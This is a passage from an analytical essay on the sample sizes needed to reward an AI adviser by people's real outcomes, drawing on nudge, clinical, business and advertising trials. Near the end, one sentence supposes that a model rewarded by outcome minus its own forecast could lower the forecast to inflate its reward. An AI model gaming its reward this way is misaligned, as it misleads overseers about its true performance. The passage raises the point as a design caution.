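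The trials had about 8,700 pupils each on average, close to the 8,800 (4,400 per arm) that the formula gives for detecting d = 0.06. But their average confidence interval was 0.30 standard deviations wide, about 3.5 times the width the formula predicts for independent pupils in trials of that size. A few very large trials may raise the average number of pupils. Education trials also often assign whole schools to each arm, and the results of pupils in the same school are correlated, which widens the interval. A trial with the average interval would need to be about 13 times as large to detect an effect of 0.06 with 80% power. Inglis judges 40% of the 141 trials uninformative.

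The table gives the number of people a repeat of each comparison would need if the measured effect were the true one. The smoking figure is based on the assumption that 2.5% of people quit without advice.

| Comparison | Measured effect | d | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge against control, journals | 8.7 points (s.e. 2.5) | 0.19 | 430 |
| Nudge against control, government | 1.4 points (s.e. 0.3) | 0.04 | 11,800 |
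| Brief advice on smoking against none | 1.66 times as many quit (1.42 to 1.94) | 0.09 | 1,850 |
| Job-search brochure against no brochure | 1.2 days of work (s.e. 1.2) | 0.01 | 158,000 |
| The same, at-risk half | 4.7 days of work (s.e. 1.75) | 0.04 | 10,900 |
| Education programme against usual teaching | 0.06 standard deviations | 0.06 | 4,400, if pupils are independent |

### Choosing between two competent answers

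Few people in these control groups had no help at all. German job seekers already received leaflets and counselling from the employment service, and pupils in the education trials had their ordinary lessons. In 39% of the government nudge trials, the control group also got a message, often an existing letter that the team was trying to improve. The Education Endowment Foundation, one of the funders of the education trials, notes in its reply, *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?*, that most of its trials compare a programme with business as usual. When a trial compares two similar programmes and finds no difference, both may have worked.

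The small effects in the table are therefore partly the effects of adding new help to help people already had. Rewarding an AI adviser by outcomes requires an even finer comparison, because two answers from the same model to the same job seeker will usually draw on the same knowledge and may share most of their content. If both answers include advice that Ana rewrite her CV and contact her old employer, but only one includes the suggestion to phone the employer, the developer has to detect the effect of that suggestion.

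Researchers rarely measure differences of this kind. DellaVigna and Linos excluded trials without a clear control group, including those that only compared two nudges, so their average effect of 1.4 percentage points doesn't measure the gap between one nudge and another. Estimates of how much smaller that gap is than the average effect vary considerably across the few direct comparisons available.

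The most encouraging result comes from the smoking trials. In Cochrane's review, patients who received more intensive advice were 1.37 times as likely to quit as those who received minimal advice (confidence interval 1.20 to 1.56). If 4.2% of people quit after brief advice, about 5.7% would quit after intensive advice. That gain of 1.5 points is nearly as large as the gain from brief advice over none, and detecting it would take about 3,100 people per arm.

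An indirect comparison gives a much smaller difference. Compared with no advice, intensive advice raised the quit rate by a factor of 1.84 and brief advice by a factor of 1.66, which implies quit rates of 4.6% and 4.2%. A developer would need about 32,000 people per arm to detect that difference. The direct comparison deserves more weight because its trials assigned similar patients to the two kinds of advice, whereas the indirect one compares results from different trials. But intensive advice also gives patients more support than brief advice, so a developer choosing between two answers of the same length can't expect as large a gain.

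Evidence from health-worker training suggests a wider gap between the two kinds of comparison. In Naqvi and colleagues' figures, the difference between two teaching methods is between a tenth and two-fifths of the effect of teaching compared with no teaching, so comparing two methods takes about 5 to 100 times as many people as comparing one method with no teaching.

Bird and colleagues compared messages that were even more alike. In the national trial, some students read about the financial benefits of completing the form, some read messages that appealed to their identity as people already applying to college, and others got help planning when and how to complete it. The researchers also varied whether they contacted students by post, email or text, and whether they offered one-to-one advice. None of these choices made a detectable difference to the results. A model has similar options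 when it chooses how to phrase a recommendation. But no version of the campaign had a detectable effect, so the trial can't show how much phrasing matters when the underlying advice works.

These comparisons are too few and too varied to give a standard discount, but an example shows the effect of a moderate one. Suppose one version of a government nudge raises take-up by 1.4 points, from 17.2% to 18.6%, and a better version has an effect a quarter larger, raising take-up to 18.95%. The developer would need about 195,000 people per arm to detect the difference between the two versions, compared with 11,800 to show that the original nudge works.

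The effect assumed in the running example now looks too large. It is meant to be the difference between two sensible pieces of advice, but its standardised size is about the same as the whole effect of an average government nudge. If the true difference were half a point, a developer would need about 14,000 people per arm to pick the better advice four times out of five, even without requiring a significant result.

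These calculations assume that both answers are competent, but a model may give some that aren't. Even the professionals who designed the government nudges sometimes failed. One redesigned website was meant to attract applications to a city board but reduced them. If one answer in ten sends job seekers to a scheme that has closed, the gap between that answer and the others could be much larger than any in the table, and it would then take far fewer outcomes to detect than a gap between two good answers.

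### When advice makes a large difference

Advice can also help a great deal when a single obstacle stands between a person and something valuable. For example, completing a financial aid form can get students money they were already entitled to. Mass messages had no detectable effect, but J-PAL, a research organisation that promotes randomised trials of social policy, reports that hands-on help with the form greatly increases the number of students who file it.

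The correct referral could have a similar effect for some job seekers. Suppose a subsidised training scheme raises an eligible person's chance of having a job six months later from 50% to 70%, and that everyone who is referred joins and nobody else does. A trial would then need only about 90 eligible people per arm. This is the strongest case for learning from outcomes, since a developer could run such a trial in a single city.

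The developer has to know who is eligible, though. If only 5% of the people who consult the adviser qualify and the developer follows everybody, the average gain falls from 20 points to 1, and the trial needs about 39,000 people per arm. If the developer records eligibility in advance, it could find the 90 people it needs per arm by screening about 1,800 users for each arm. But it would have no reason to ask about eligibility unless it already suspected that this particular scheme mattered.

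Large effects of this kind also stop separating a model's answers as the model improves. An answer that mentions the scheme is far better than one that omits it, but two answers that both mention it may differ only in tone. A developer could use outcomes to correct the omission quickly, but the remaining differences could then be as small as those between two government letters.

The developer often won't need outcomes to correct the advice. An employment adviser who reads the two answers can point out within minutes that one leaves out a scheme for which the person qualifies, without waiting six months for outcomes. Raters do poorly when the value of advice depends on events they can't foresee, but eligibility rules are usually written down, so raters can check them.

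Outcomes are more useful when experts don't know about the obstacle. Suppose a benefits office rejects half of all online applications because of a fault in its website, but only a tenth of paper applications. Advice to apply online would look good to a rater. A developer that recorded the results of about 20 applications of each kind would have a good chance of discovering that applying online was worse.

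## What have trials of AI advice been able to detect?

Researchers have run randomised trials of AI advice on personal problems, treating patients and running small businesses. Three of these trials measured outcomes between two weeks and two months later, and none found a clear average benefit to well-being, health or profits. The advice may have had little effect, or the trials may have been too small to detect it. Their confidence intervals help to distinguish these explanations. A 95% interval is about 3.9 standard errors wide, and a trial has 80% power when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors. The smallest effect a trial could reliably detect is therefore about 0.7 times the width of its interval.

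### Personal problems and well-being

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran the trial in which GPT-4o discussed personal problems with people in eight arms and hobbies with people in a ninth. Luettgau and colleagues found that two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. The chatbot made suggestions about hobbies too, and 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed them. People were less likely to follow advice about careers (65%) than about health (73%). If only 65% of people followed the advice, the running example would need about 23,000 people per arm instead of 9,800.

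The researchers combined 90 questionnaire items into one well-being score and measured how much each person's score had changed since before the conversation. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group's change was 0.09 lower than the hobby group's (interval 0.15 to 0.03 lower). By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher).

These figures are in units of the score. Standardising them requires the standard deviation of the changes, which we can estimate from the intervals. At follow-up, about 970 people had talked to a version of GPT-4o that had access to their personal details, and about as many had talked to one that didn't. The two groups differed in well-being by 0.05, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.08, so the standard error was about 0.018. With groups of this size, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.4. The comparison between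 advice and hobbies gives nearly the same figure. Personalisation therefore had a standardised effect of about 0.12, and a repeat trial would need about 1,000 people per arm to detect it.

Treating 0.05 as d would give 6,280 people per arm. That would be about right if the researchers had measured well-being only at the end, assuming the scores have a standard deviation near 1, as such scores usually do. But they also measured it before the conversation, and a person's scores at different times were highly correlated (0.89 or more), so subtracting each person's starting score removed most of the spread between people. A trial of ordinary size can therefore detect the benefit of personalisation, even though it is small compared with the differences in well-being between people.

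The design was much better for comparing prompts than for comparing advice with hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues tested all eight combinations of three prompt features (personal details, safety guidance and an instruction to give concrete steps), so every person in the advice arms counted towards all three comparisons. The comparison with hobbies was less precise because it had about 1,950 people in the advice arms but only 240 in the hobby group. It had 80% power to detect a difference only if it was about 0.08 or larger, which is 0.19 standard deviations of the changes. If the same people had been split into two equal groups, the trial could have detected a difference of 0.05 with the same power. The researchers did no formal power calculation and based their sample size on similar studies.

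The trial therefore doesn't rule out a small lasting benefit. The top of the interval, 0.04, is about a tenth of a standard deviation of the changes, which is more than twice the standardised effect in the running example. The control group also had a friendly conversation that included suggestions, so the trial can't show how either group would have compared with people who talked to no chatbot.

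Personalisation was the only one of the three prompt features with a detectable effect on later well-being. The estimate is at least 2.5 standard errors from zero, so it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons, which requires 2.4, but might not if the correction also covered the trial's other outcomes. When discussing how people rated the advice, Luettgau and colleagues argue that such corrections are unnecessary because their analysis is Bayesian, meaning that it combines the data with prior assumptions about likely values. Such an analysis guards against false positives when the prior assumptions pull large estimates towards zero. In the comparison of prompts, however, the priors for changes in well-being had a standard deviation of 2, five times that of the changes themselves, so they would have pulled the estimates very little. Even people who received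 personalised advice did no better than the hobby group (a difference of less than 0.001, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.06).

People who said they had followed the advice improved by 0.11 more at follow-up (0.06 to 0.15) than people who said they hadn't, a difference over twice the effect of personalisation. But followers may have been more motivated from the start, as Luettgau and colleagues point out, and so more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better. The trial's results support this. People who later said they had followed the advice had already improved more by the end of the conversation, before they could have acted on it. In the hobby group, where the suggestions had nothing to do with a personal problem, followers also improved by 0.17 more than non-followers. And because people reported on the advice and on their well-being in the same session, those who felt better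 may have been more willing to say they had followed it.

The trial provided little evidence about harm. In each arm, about 6 to 8% of people got noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression and anxiety, and the rates did not differ detectably. With 240 people in the hobby group, the trial had 80% power to detect only an increase from 7% to about 12% or more. If advice had made one extra person in 40 worse, the trial would probably have missed it. The researchers also used a second model to screen GPT-4o's replies and replace any that looked harmful. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen a potentially harmful reply, which is too few to change an average noticeably.

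### Advice to clinicians in Kenya

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested advice given to clinicians rather than to patients, in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, see the patients and type their notes into a shared records system. A tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, which returns suggestions and a green, yellow or red signal. The officer may ignore both. The researchers randomised the 103 officers rather than the patients because an officer who learned something from the tool during one visit would probably remember it in the next.

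The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know the patient's arm decided whether treatment had failed. The main analysis included 9,347 of the 9,691 patients enrolled. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

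On these figures, failures were slightly more common with the tool, with an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.08. The odds are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. For rare events, this means roughly 23% fewer failures.

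Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the most likely reason is that the two arms were unevenly spread across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer who had the tool and 401 saw one who did not. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how such an imbalance can reverse a result.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
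|---|---|---|
| Failures in clinic 1 | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Failures in clinic 2 | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool reduces failures in each clinic, but its total is still worse because three-quarters of its patients attend clinic 1, where failures are common whoever treats them. Adjusting for clinic removes this difference by comparing patients within the same clinic. An officer who sees many patients who are especially likely to need further care can distort the totals in the same way.

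The adjusted estimate is the better guide to the tool's effect, though it is open to doubt. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, which makes this agreement weaker evidence. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the tool's arm and 29 in the other, a gap too large to put down to chance. Both are small shares of the patients, but with only about 100 failures in each arm, the outcomes of the 32 extra missing patients could affect the estimate. A developer that rewarded each visit by its outcome and averaged the rewards would have missed these complications and concluded, from more than 9,000 outcomes, that the tool did slight harm.

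Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. They multiplied the sample by 1.5 because patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes. With the patients it had, the trial could reliably detect a fall from 2.0% to about 1.1%. The adjusted results suggest a smaller benefit of about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. The trial was too small to establish a benefit of that size, since detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 16,000 patients per arm, three and a half times as many as it had. Such a fall would mean preventing a quarter of treatment failures, a considerable achievement for a tool that cost $0.04 per patient to run.

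Deaths and hospital admissions matter more than return visits, but they were much rarer, with 14 in the tool's arm and 17 in the other (about 0.3% and 0.4% of patients). Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations by two outside academics indicating that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The sample-size formula likewise gives about 59,000 patients per arm to detect a one-quarter reduction in a rate of 0.37%, even if patients' outcomes were independent. After discussing the cost and logistics, the researchers and their partners decided not to extend the trial. It had enrolled its patients in 12 weeks, and at that pace enrolling 100,000 would have taken more than two years.

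Expert ratings gave a clear result from far fewer visits. Physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, and their odds of judging the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool (1.28 to 2.36). For the treatment plan, the odds ratio was 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34). The ratings were more sensitive partly because the physicians were judging what the officer wrote, which the tool could change directly. A patient's recovery also depends on the illness, whether she takes the medicine and what happens at home.

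Some of the improvement in the notes may not reflect better care, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. The trial found no detectable change in whether feverish patients got the correct antibiotic treatment, or in how officers diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. These comparisons were often small (315 patients for the antibiotics), so they can't rule out a change in care. The median satisfaction score among 826 surveyed patients was 4 out of 5 in both arms, but the patients never saw the tool and most couldn't have judged a diagnosis.

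Korom and colleagues (2025) had earlier studied an almost identical tool across about 40,000 visits in the same network of clinics. According to Agweyu and colleagues, that study found more complete notes, closer adherence to clinical standards and, as a result, fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. Together, the two studies are fairly convincing evidence that the tool changes what officers record, but they do not establish whether patients recover more often.

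Part of the problem may be that officers often didn't take the advice. The experts examined 1,000 visits in which the tool had shown a red signal, its most serious warning. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of these visits, but officers followed it fully in only 19.5% and ignored it in 23.2%. A trial of the tool therefore measures the combined effect of the advice and the officers' response to it. If officers ignored good advice and the patient did badly, an outcome reward would still count that result against the model.

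### A business adviser for entrepreneurs

Small businesses offer a more direct test, since the person who gets the advice also decides what to do with it. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 Kenyan business owners and gave half a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp that answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other half received links to business guides, which earlier research suggests people rarely use. The researchers asked all the owners about their revenue and profit three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began, then combined the figures into an index of performance.

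The average effect in Otis and colleagues' trial was 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.16. The trial could reliably detect an average effect of about 0.16, which for monthly profit is roughly 4,400 Kenyan shillings, or 17% of the control group's average. An adviser that raised every owner's profits by 5% would be valuable, but this trial would probably have missed it. The result also depended on a few very successful businesses. When the researchers lowered their cap on extreme values, the estimate fell from 0.05 to −0.01.

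Repeated surveys and adjustment for earlier performance improved the trial's precision about as much as doubling the number of owners would have. With one outcome per owner and about 320 owners in each arm, it would have been able to detect only effects of 0.22 or more.

Otis and colleagues then split the owners at the median of their earlier performance. In the working paper, the adviser's effect was 0.27 standard deviations higher for the stronger half than for the weaker half. The stronger businesses did about 15% better with the adviser and the weaker ones about 8% worse. If this is right, the average effect was near zero because the adviser helped some owners and harmed others.

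There are good reasons to take this result seriously. The researchers registered the split on 21 August 2023, after the surveys that preceded the trial and before the first one that could show an effect. They also took earlier performance into account when they randomised, so the two arms were similar within each half. Otis and colleagues list three splits in the appendix to the published paper: earlier performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. Only the split by earlier performance gave a significant difference. Its p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the adviser had the same effect on both halves) was 0.01, or 0.03 after a correction for testing all three splits.

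The size of the gap is much less certain. Each half's effect is estimated from half the owners, so its variance is twice that of the overall estimate. Subtracting one half's effect from the other's doubles the variance again. The standard error of the gap is therefore about twice that of the average effect, or 0.11, and the trial had 80% power only for a gap of about 0.31 or more. If the true gap were 0.10, the trial would have had about a 15% chance of a significant result, and by Gelman and Carlin's method the significant estimates would have averaged about 0.28. The working paper reported almost the same gap, so its result is quite compatible with a true gap of 0.10.

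The estimated gap has changed between versions of the paper, although no participants were added. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version later published in *Management Science*, gives it only as "over 0.20" standard deviations. It also makes a more cautious claim about the stronger businesses, which "may have benefited". In its appendix, the corrected p-value is 0.02 for the harm to weaker businesses and 0.09 for the benefit to stronger ones, so the harm is better supported. A repeat trial should recruit enough owners to detect a gap smaller than 0.27. Detecting a gap of 0.10 would take about ten times as many owners.

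The explanation for the gap is more tentative than the gap itself. In an exploratory analysis of the messages, Otis and colleagues found that stronger and weaker performers asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different suggestions. Weaker performers with the adviser were about 12 percentage points more likely to report discounts or advertising than those without it. Stronger performers showed no such increase, and more often made changes specific to their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts. The same answer could therefore have helped one owner and harmed another, depending on which suggestions each tried.

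The trial's profit data would be hard to use for rewarding individual responses. The average owner who used the adviser received more than 20 suggestions. If her profits then rose, they would not show which suggestion had helped, or whether she had done better by using her own judgement to ignore the others. About 12% of the owners with access never asked the adviser a question, so their profits count towards the trial's average but there is no response to reward.

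### Comparing one model with another

None of the three trials compared two models. The business adviser used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and the other two trials used versions of GPT-4o. Much stronger models have followed, which is why Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark". A current model might well have larger effects than these trials measured, so the trials are more useful as a guide to how much data it takes to measure an effect of a given size.

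The table gives the smallest effect each comparison could reliably detect, in standard deviations of the outcome the researchers analysed. It also gives how many times larger each trial would have to be to detect an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, as in the running example.

| Comparison | Smallest detectable effect (d) | Increase in size needed for d = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice against hobbies | 0.19 | 23 times |
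| Personalised against other advice | 0.13 | 10 times |
| AI Consult against usual care | 0.07 | 3 times |
| Business adviser against guides | 0.16 | 15 times |
| Gap between strong and weak businesses | 0.31 | 60 times |

The clinical trial was the most sensitive by this measure because it had the most people. But treatment failures were so rare that even an effect of 0.07 standard deviations meant preventing nearly half of them.

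Choosing between two strong models would still take far more data than testing one against usual care. Suppose AI Consult reduces failures to 1.5%, and a newer model would prevent a tenth of the remaining failures, lowering the rate to 1.35%. Detecting that improvement would take about 98,000 patients per arm, even if their outcomes were independent. Enrolling them at the Kenyan trial's pace would take nearly five years, and the clinics would probably have replaced both models by then.

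The comparison between personalised and other advice is the closest of these to a choice between two policies, because both groups talked to the same model and only the information in its prompt differed. Fewer than 2,000 people were enough to detect a difference, mainly because the researchers knew how each person felt beforehand and could subtract it. This method would not help with the job seekers, because they all start without a job and subtracting the same starting point from each of them would not reduce the differences between them.

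## Why do people's outcomes vary so much, and how far can the noise be reduced?

Better measurement can sometimes reduce the noise in people's outcomes, and a developer that removes half the variance needs half as many people. How much it can remove depends on how much of the variation anyone could have predicted before giving the advice. Advertisers face the same problem, and researchers have measured it using data from millions of customers.

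### Thirty-five cents of effect, 75 dollars of noise

*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 experiments in which large US retailers and financial firms randomised who saw their online adverts. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and the median one reached over a million people.

Lewis and Rao show the difficulty with a representative retail campaign. The adverts cost 14 cents per person, and half of each extra dollar of sales is profit. If the adverts raise sales by 35 cents per person, the retailer earns 17.5 cents for every 14 it spends, a return of 25% in two weeks. But most people buy nothing in those two weeks and a few spend a lot. Average spending is $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75, so d is 0.35/75, or about 0.0047. With two equal arms, each arm's average is 17.5 cents from the overall average, so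 the adverts account for about 0.0000054 of the variance in sales (0.175²/75²).

If the retailer splits 2 million people equally between the arms, the standard error of the difference is 10.6 cents, and the true effect is 3.3 times that. Lewis and Rao use a one-sided 5% test, which requires a gap of at least 1.65 standard errors, so the trial detects the effect about 95% of the time. With 200,000 people in total, the standard error is 33.5 cents, nearly as large as the effect itself, and the trial misses the effect about 74% of the time. With the two-sided test used for the job seekers, the retailer would need about 720,000 people per arm for 80% power.

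That is only enough to show that the adverts had some effect. A retailer also wants to know whether they were worth the money, and only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. Comparing two versions of an advert is harder still. Lewis and Rao expect it to work only when one is much better than the other, which is discouraging for a developer choosing between two competent answers.

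The published article, Lewis and Rao (2015), *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, has a milder title and conclusion than the earlier version. It describes informative experiments as costly and potentially infeasible for many firms, but adds that randomised trials "represent progress" because they produce unbiased information. Both versions have the same main result, that the median confidence interval for a campaign's return is more than 100 percentage points wide.

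With effects this small, a slight difference between the groups can distort the result more than the noise does. Lewis and Rao give the example of an advert that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 from each extra buyer, so it breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. They calculate that if the advertiser targets people who are 10% more likely to buy anyway, comparing viewers with non-viewers would show a difference about 600 times the effect of the advert. This is correct if "10%" means 10 percentage points (0.10 × 6,000). If it means 10% more than a baseline of 5%, the targeted people are only half a percentage point more likely to buy, and the difference is 30 times the effect, which would still make the comparison useless.

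*Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) describes a case in which researchers at Yahoo ignored an experiment's control group and compared customers who had seen the adverts with customers who hadn't. The estimated effect was three times as large as the experimental one and had the opposite sign. People who spent more time on Yahoo saw more adverts, but they bought less from the advertised retailer whether they saw them or not.

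### Is advice like advertising?

Adverts and advice both compete with many other influences, and the recipient decides what to do about them. Because both are cheap, they can be worthwhile even when their effects are far too small to measure. If a more thorough answer costs 10 cents more to generate, and a job is worth $5,000 to the person who finds one, the better answer pays for itself if it gets one more person in 50,000 into work. Detecting that effect would take about 9.8 billion people per arm, more than the population of the world.

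Employment is much less noisy than sales. The standard deviation of sales is about ten times the average, but when half of people are employed, the standard deviation of employment equals its average. A 5% increase in sales gives a d of 0.0047, while a 5% increase in employment, from 50% to 52.5%, gives a d of 0.05, so detecting it takes about 6,300 people per arm instead of 720,000. Rare outcomes, such as starting a successful company or losing one's savings, don't have this advantage because they are as lopsided as sales. People also ask for advice and usually read it, whereas Lewis and Rao estimate that even an intense campaign gets only about 2% of the attention a person gives to adverts.

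Advertisers can collect data on outcomes more easily than AI developers can. Retailers already record sales, and for the Yahoo experiment researchers matched nearly 1.6 million customers to their Yahoo accounts by name and either email or postal address. An AI developer has no record of which users found work. It would have to ask them or get permission to consult government records, so each outcome would cost more to collect.

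### How predictable are people's lives?

A developer can't remove noise that nobody could have predicted. Researchers measure predictability with R², the share of the variance in an outcome that a forecast accounts for among people whose outcomes the forecaster has not seen. A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and one no better than predicting the average for everyone has an R² of 0.

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. Hundreds of researchers competed to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their families, including school grades and material hardship. They had nearly 13,000 pieces of information on each family, collected from the child's birth to age 9 in a study of thousands of US families. The best forecast of grades had an R² of 0.19, and the winning models did only modestly better than a simple regression on four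 variables chosen by an expert. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), the teams' errors were very similar, which suggests that some children's outcomes were hard to predict with any algorithm.

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They distinguish learning error, which a better algorithm or more training data can reduce, from irreducible error, which remains because people with identical records have different outcomes. A girl they call Bella had a stable childhood, but her father died after the last survey available to the forecasters, and she eventually dropped out of school. A boy they call Charles attended school online and spent one term in the basement playing video games. His grade average that term was 1.75 on a four-point scale,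 compared with a forecast of 3.15, and his grades recovered when his mother made him work upstairs.

No questionnaire could have recorded a death that hadn't happened yet, just as no adviser could have known that Ben's old employer would stop hiring the week he called. Charles's result was partly an accident of timing, and an average over several years would have measured his schooling more accurately. Some relevant facts existed at the time but were missing from the data, but Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have made the forecasts much better.

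The Challenge covered only six outcomes, which might have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, trying up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Measures that combine several survey answers had a median of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the rest. This is probably because chance effects on single answers partly cancel out.

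These figures may be too pessimistic for job seekers. The forecasts looked six years ahead, at an age when people change quickly, whereas six months leaves less time for things to go wrong. Cantrell and colleagues also trained their models on about 2,000 families at most, though larger datasets don't always help. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026), which they cite, found that a small survey gave better forecasts of births and adoptions than a large government register, mostly because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. An employment adviser could similarly ask whether somebody already has an interview arranged.

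Language models have made some progress in predicting life events. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, wrote out the lives of about 65,000 people in Germany as sequences of events and trained a 24-billion-parameter language model to continue them. The model predicted the type of the next event correctly 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method. Most of the gain was in timing, since the model got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, against 15.0% for XGBoost.

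These percentages aren't comparable with R². Many of the events also follow a schedule. For example, the end of military service nearly always comes after its start, and the researchers entered a retirement at 67 for anyone with no record of retiring earlier. The model's predictions of when a particular kind of event would next happen were wrong by 4.2 years on average. The results therefore don't show that it could predict who will have a job in six months.

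### Adjusting for a forecast

Even a mediocre forecast is useful in a trial. Suppose a developer estimates each job seeker's chance of employment before giving any advice. It can then compare people with what it expected of them, and only the part of the outcome that the forecast missed still counts as noise. If the forecast accounts for a share R² of the variance, a share 1 − R² remains, and the number of people the trial needs falls in proportion:

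n with adjustment = n × (1 − R²)

For a single earlier measurement, R² is the square of its correlation with the outcome. The table applies the formula to the running example.

| Forecast | R² | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9,800 |
| As good as the median forecast in Cantrell and colleagues | 0.03 | 9,500 |
| Slightly better than the best forecast of school grades | 0.20 | 7,800 |
| As good as past sales in the best advertising cases | 0.40 | 5,900 |
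| An earlier measurement correlated at 0.7 | 0.49 | 5,000 |
| Better than any forecast described above | 0.90 | 980 |

An R² of 0.2 reduces the required sample by only a fifth, and even that takes a good forecast. For example, a forecaster would have to divide job seekers into two equal groups, one in which about 72% later find work and one in which about 28% do.

Online companies know this method as CUPED, short for "controlled-experiment using pre-experiment data". The developer replaces each person's outcome y with

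y − θ(x − x̄)

where x is something it knew about the person before the trial, x̄ is the average of x across both arms, and θ is the slope of the line that best predicts y from x. Suppose x is the forecast chance of a job, the average forecast is 50%, and θ is 1. If Ana's forecast was 70%, her adjusted outcome is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. If Ben's was 30%, his is 0 + 0.2, or 0.2. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but Ana, who got the worse advice, still has the higher score.

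The adjustment doesn't bias the comparison, because randomisation makes x similar on average in both arms. Subtracting each person's starting score, as Luettgau and colleagues did, is the same as setting θ to 1. That works well when the two scores are as closely correlated as theirs (0.89). If the spread of scores stays the same, subtraction leaves 22% of the variance and CUPED leaves 21%. At a correlation of 0.7, the figures are 60% and 51%, and below 0.5 subtraction adds more noise than it removes.

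Lewis and Rao found that past sales were the best predictor of later sales, and that adjusting for them reduced the variance by up to 40%. The 2013 paper by Deng and colleagues that introduced CUPED reported reductions of up to 50%. Halving the variance reduces the standard error by only 29%. To make the standard error ten times smaller, a forecast would need to explain 99% of the variance.

For the job seekers, who all start without a job, the developer could use occupation, age, work history and months out of work, or have a language model combine all of this into one number by reading what the person wrote and estimating her chance of having a job in six months. The model would make this estimate before she is randomly assigned her advice. The trial can be fair even if the forecast is inaccurate. If the model is too optimistic about everybody by the same amount, subtracting the average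 removes the error. If its forecasts are worthless, θ will be close to zero and the adjustment will do almost nothing. LifeSentence doesn't give reliable probabilities, but a developer could have it continue the same life 100 times and count how often the person finds work.

The forecast must not use anything that happened after the advice. If advice B works by getting people to phone former colleagues, a developer that adjusts for the number of calls they made will remove the benefit it is trying to measure. The forecaster should also be separate from the model in training. Reinforcement learning algorithms often subtract a forecast, called a baseline, from each reward. But if a model's reward were the outcome minus its own stated forecast, the model could increase its reward by lowering its forecast.

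### Leaving out people whom the choice doesn't affect

Noise also comes from people who would have received the same treatment in either arm. In the first Yahoo experiment, sales rose by nearly 5%, but the result wasn't significant even with nearly 1.6 million customers. If the adverts had only broken even, the trial would have had a 21% chance of detecting an effect. In a follow-up study, the researchers made the arms equal in size, used two years of each customer's past purchases, and ignored purchases made before a customer first saw the advert. They also recorded which people in the control group would have seen the advert, and compared only those people with the people in the treatment group who did see it. Lewis and colleagues report that the estimate was again about 5% and was significant this time, though the confidence intervals were still wide.

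A developer comparing two models could do this more easily than an advertiser, because it can generate both models' answers to Ana's question before choosing which one to send. If both models give her the same advice, her outcome doesn't help determine which model is better.

If the old model gives advice B to 30% of job seekers and the new one gives it to 80%, detecting the 1-point difference between them takes about 39,200 people per arm. If everyone who would get advice B from the old model would also get it from the new one, the models disagree about half of users, and the difference among those users is the full 2 points. A developer that compares only those users needs 9,800 of them per arm, which it can find among 19,600 users per arm. Unlike leaving out people who ignored the advice, this doesn't bring back bias, because the developer excludes people based only on what the models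 would have told them and applies the same rule in both arms.

### Does it help to wait longer?

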